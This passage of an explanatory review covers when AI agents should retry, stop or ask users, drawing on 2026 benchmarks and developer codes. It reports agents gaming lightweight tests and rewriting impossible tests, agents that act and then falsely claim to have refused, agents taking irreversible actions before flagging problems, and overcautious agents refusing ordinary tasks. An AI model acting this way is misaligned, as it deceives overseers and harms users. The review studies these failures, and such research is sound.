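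A check can also mislead when the task is possible. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that repeatedly optimise code against a lightweight test. The test score rose without any improvement in the real task in 73.8% of GPU code optimisations and 46.8% of algorithm optimisations. This can happen without a trick like GPT-5's class, because code tuned to a narrow test may do no better elsewhere. The paper also considers having the agent criticise its work after a sudden jump in the score. Such a jump could be a useful warning sign in a repair loop too.

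### The escalation calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat escalation as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and A the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

(1 − p) × W > A, or equivalently p < 1 − A / W

If an error has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 1, the confidence threshold for acting is 90%. At 81% confidence, acting has an expected loss of 0.19 × 10 = 1.9, so the agent should ask. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should act.

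The calculation works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is right 81% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95% will act when it should ask, with an expected loss of 1.9 instead of 1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, with this threshold, the expected loss rises as a constant bias in the estimate gets larger in either direction.

The formula also assumes that the user can resolve the problem. Suppose that the user can do so only with probability u, and that otherwise the agent acts on its original answer. Asking is then worthwhile only if

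u × (1 − p) × W > A

At 81% confidence and u = 0.5, the expected saving is 0.95, slightly less than the penalty for asking. Whoever wrote the problem about Mary's clients can say what "50 more" means, but someone who asked for a proof of an open conjecture probably can't supply the missing lemma. The agent could then return a partial result and say what is missing, an option that the choice between acting and asking leaves out.

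A similar calculation shows when to try again before asking. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 1, another attempt carries a penalty of 0.1, and a sound checker will judge the attempt. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%, because a success makes the question unnecessary. In experiments with repair loops, this chance usually fell over successive rounds, so an agent with a high initial fix rate might try a few times and then ask.

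### Concrete reasons to stop

An agent rarely has a reliable estimate of p, but its programmers can choose observable events that should end the repair. Nourry and Higo (2026) do this in *RELAY* for old software that no longer builds. Such software can fail even though nobody has changed its code, because downloads disappear and package repositories delete old versions. Their system, Relay, first applies repair rules that it has already tested on similar failures. If the build still fails and no rule applies, Relay passes the case to an AI agent, which can work out a repair for that case alone. Relay doesn't ask a user, but its reasons for stopping would suit a system that did.

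Apart from success, three events end the rule-based repair:

- Two consecutive attempts end in the same failure.
- No available rule applies to the failure.
- The repair would require an action outside the permitted scope.

To recognise a repeated failure, Relay removes details such as file paths and line numbers from the error message before comparing it with the last one. If the error changes, Relay keeps the edit and continues, because fixing one fault often exposes another. For example, a missing download can hide an incompatible compiler. Comparing errors is more informative than counting rounds, since a run that finds a new fault each time may be making progress. The comparison can also show that a loop is stuck even when its drafts differ.

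The permitted scope covers the build environment, such as package versions and download addresses, but not the program's source code or the recorded input that once crashed it. Before running the build, Relay rejects any attempt to change the source code or that input, so neither a rule nor an agent can get a build to pass by deleting the code that fails. Relay also runs the crashing input to check whether the restored program still behaves as it once did.

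Relay records why it stopped. If a required file is no longer available anywhere, or the machines running the build have failed, Relay defers the case instead of passing it to the agent, which couldn't solve it. This applies the escalation formula's condition that the recipient must be able to help.

The agent has its own limits of five builds, 70 turns and 600,000 tokens per case, and it stops early if two consecutive builds leave the failure unchanged. Depending on the model, the agent restored 10 to 16 of 57 builds that the rules had failed to repair. Nourry and Higo note that it might have restored more with larger budgets.

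Of the 2,451 cases that Relay tried to repair, 11.7% later built successfully without any repair. This suggests that when a failure may depend on outside services, an agent should repeat the check without changing anything before asking a person.

### What to include in a handover

When Relay passes on a case, the agent receives the current failure, the full repair history and the build files. A person needs similar information in a shorter form. Suppose a loop has failed on the problem about Mary's clients because the verifier keeps reading "50 more" as 50 clients on day 2. A useful handover could contain:

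- **The failing step:** step 2, the number of clients on day 2.
- **What the agent tried:** using 150 for day 2 gives 250 for day 3, which the verifier rejected twice. Using 50 gives 350, which it accepted.
- **The best attempt so far:** the solution ending in 250, with a note that step 2 is in dispute.
- **The question:** were there 50 clients on day 2, or 50 more than on day 1?

The question is the most important part because the user can answer it in a few seconds without checking the arithmetic. If the agent instead wrote "The solution failed verification. How should I proceed?", the user would have to find the ambiguity.

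Handing a task to another model requires more care about what history to include. In Li and Li's experiments with Lean, the model often copied a failed proof when the prompt included one. A short description of what failed may therefore be more useful to a model than the full text of every attempt.

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for such exchanges. It records an agent's decision not to act as a separate event, which distinguishes it from silence, a timeout or a crash. It also records any change a person makes to the agent's output, and the reason for it. CHAP is a draft from a company, Brightbeam AI, and does not test whether the format leads to better decisions.

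### Whether agents ask when they should

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents refuse or ask for clarification when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is straightforward, and the other is nearly identical but contains a problem that should make the agent refuse or ask. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version before summarising it. In the altered task, the document is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

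An agent got credit for a pair only if it completed the first task and stopped on the second, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. On tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, a program checked whether the agent had taken the critical action. A language model judged from the agent's final message whether the agent had refused, asked a question or claimed to have finished.

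The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the straightforward tasks but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the altered ones. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, but they may not be better at stopping, because newer versions within the tested model families did not consistently improve at it.

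The outcomes on the altered tasks show several ways of failing:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped and told the user | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but didn't explain | 17.8% |
| Carried on as though nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

A silent halt avoids the wrong action, but the user may not know the task is unfinished. The last outcome is rare but the most dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened. It occurred in about one in ten GPT-5.1 runs on tasks that involved changing something. In another case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Asking at that point can't restore the original booking, so an agent should check for problems before taking any step it can't undo.

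The type of problem mattered more than when it appeared. On average, the models handled 61% of pairs correctly when a tool was missing or broken, but only 33% when the instructions contradicted each other. A failed check in a repair loop is an obvious sign of trouble, like a broken tool. But if the loop fails because the problem is ambiguous, the agent may be much less likely to notice that it needs to ask the user.

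Agents sometimes noticed the problem and still failed. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. This resembles the experiments in which revisers received correct feedback but didn't act on it.

Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a request for clarification equally, so their results don't show whether the agents asked useful questions. The results also don't show how often deployed agents ask, because half of the benchmark's tasks contain a problem by design, and the share in everyday work is probably different.

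DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how readily models ask a person when told how accurate a prediction rule is. Eight models used records of real decisions to predict outcomes, such as whether a loan application would succeed. Each prompt included a simple rule for predicting the outcome and the rule's accuracy, for example 91%. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or ask a person. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask half the time.

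This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. By the escalation formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as though an error was about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano as though it was eleven times as bad. The larger model asked less readily in this family but more readily in the Qwen family, so size doesn't predict the threshold. When the prompt didn't include the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested.

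Stating the penalty for an error helped mainly when the model also reasoned at length. With errors penalized four times as heavily as questions, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 62.0% to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the Qwen model made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it hadn't seen in training. But the training had taught it to use an estimate of its accuracy, not to produce a reliable one, so when it wasn't given an estimate, it made up figures and its score dropped to about 84%.

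### What the user's feedback adds

Asking the user a question is useful only if the answer leads to a better result. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed responses with and without feedback. In one experiment, they took good responses and introduced errors, for example by deleting the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts. A model then wrote the feedback. The other experiment used real conversations in which users had complained about a response. A language model judged whether each revision fixed the problem.

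| Data and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped the smaller model more, but with real complaints it also removed over 60% of Gemini 3 Flash's remaining failures. The results for inserted errors are more reliable, because the judge's verdicts on them agreed well with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on real complaints was weak (0.24).

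These users volunteered their complaints after seeing a response, which isn't the same as answering an agent's question. A question might get more precise information, or it might miss a problem the agent hasn't noticed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model may fail to identify a repair that user feedback made possible. They took cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision without it had not, then used a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which was better. For real complaints, it chose the successful repair in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's. The remaining verdicts were not all preferences for the unrepaired version, because the judge could also declare a tie.

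In another test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by the smaller model. It chose the successful repair 87.7% of the time on problems that it could fix itself without feedback, but only 72.2% on problems where it had needed feedback. Gemini's weaknesses as a reviser and as a judge therefore overlap. If a user resolves the ambiguity about Mary's clients and the loop sends the new solution back to the same verifier, the verifier may reject that one too. To prevent this, the loop has to add the user's answer to the problem that the verifier receives.

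### Developers' rules about failing a task

Some developers have published rules about how an agent may behave when it can't complete a task. In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. The draft puts human control above completing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It also prohibits models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its effect (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

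Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats it as unintended behaviour when Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Under Microsoft's rule, an agent facing an impossible test should let the test fail instead of rewriting it. An agent could follow that rule and still stop without telling anyone. CHAP's requirement to record the decision is meant to prevent this. A system needs both for its users to know what happened.

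*ImpossibleBench* shows the limits of written rules. GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, even under strict instructions to behave much as Microsoft's draft requires. A code of conduct used in training may work better than an instruction in a prompt. Compliance doesn't depend on the model when a program can enforce the rule, as Relay does by rejecting changes to protected files.

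### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks about everything leaves the user with the work that it was meant to take over. Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks and has an 81% chance of being right on half of them and 95% on the other half. With an error cost of 10 and a question cost of 1, its total expected cost depends on when it asks:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 |
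| Always ask | 100 |
| Ask only at 81% confidence | 75 |

Always asking is better than never asking here, but 50 of the questions cost more than the errors they would prevent. If all the tasks were at 95%, always asking would cost twice as much as never asking.

An agent can ask more needless questions than useful ones even if it proceeds without asking on most problem-free tasks. Suppose 5% of tasks contain a real problem, and the agent stops to ask on 59% of those, close to the average in *AGENTABSTAIN*. If it also stops on 10% of the other tasks, it will raise about 30 real problems and 95 false alarms in 1,000 tasks. A user who gets about three false alarms for every real problem may start approving requests without reading them, and then asking no longer prevents errors.

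Some models show a trade-off between stopping needlessly and failing to stop when they should. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly on 79.0% of the altered tasks but completed only 76.5% of the straightforward ones. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the straightforward tasks but stopped on only 43.6% of the altered ones. Some of Opus's failures on the straightforward tasks may have been incorrect actions rather than needless refusals.

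Making questions easier to answer reduces the burden of each one without making the agent less cautious. If a clear handover cuts that burden from 1 to 0.5, the confidence level below which the agent should ask rises from 90% to 95%, so it can ask about more of its doubtful answers.
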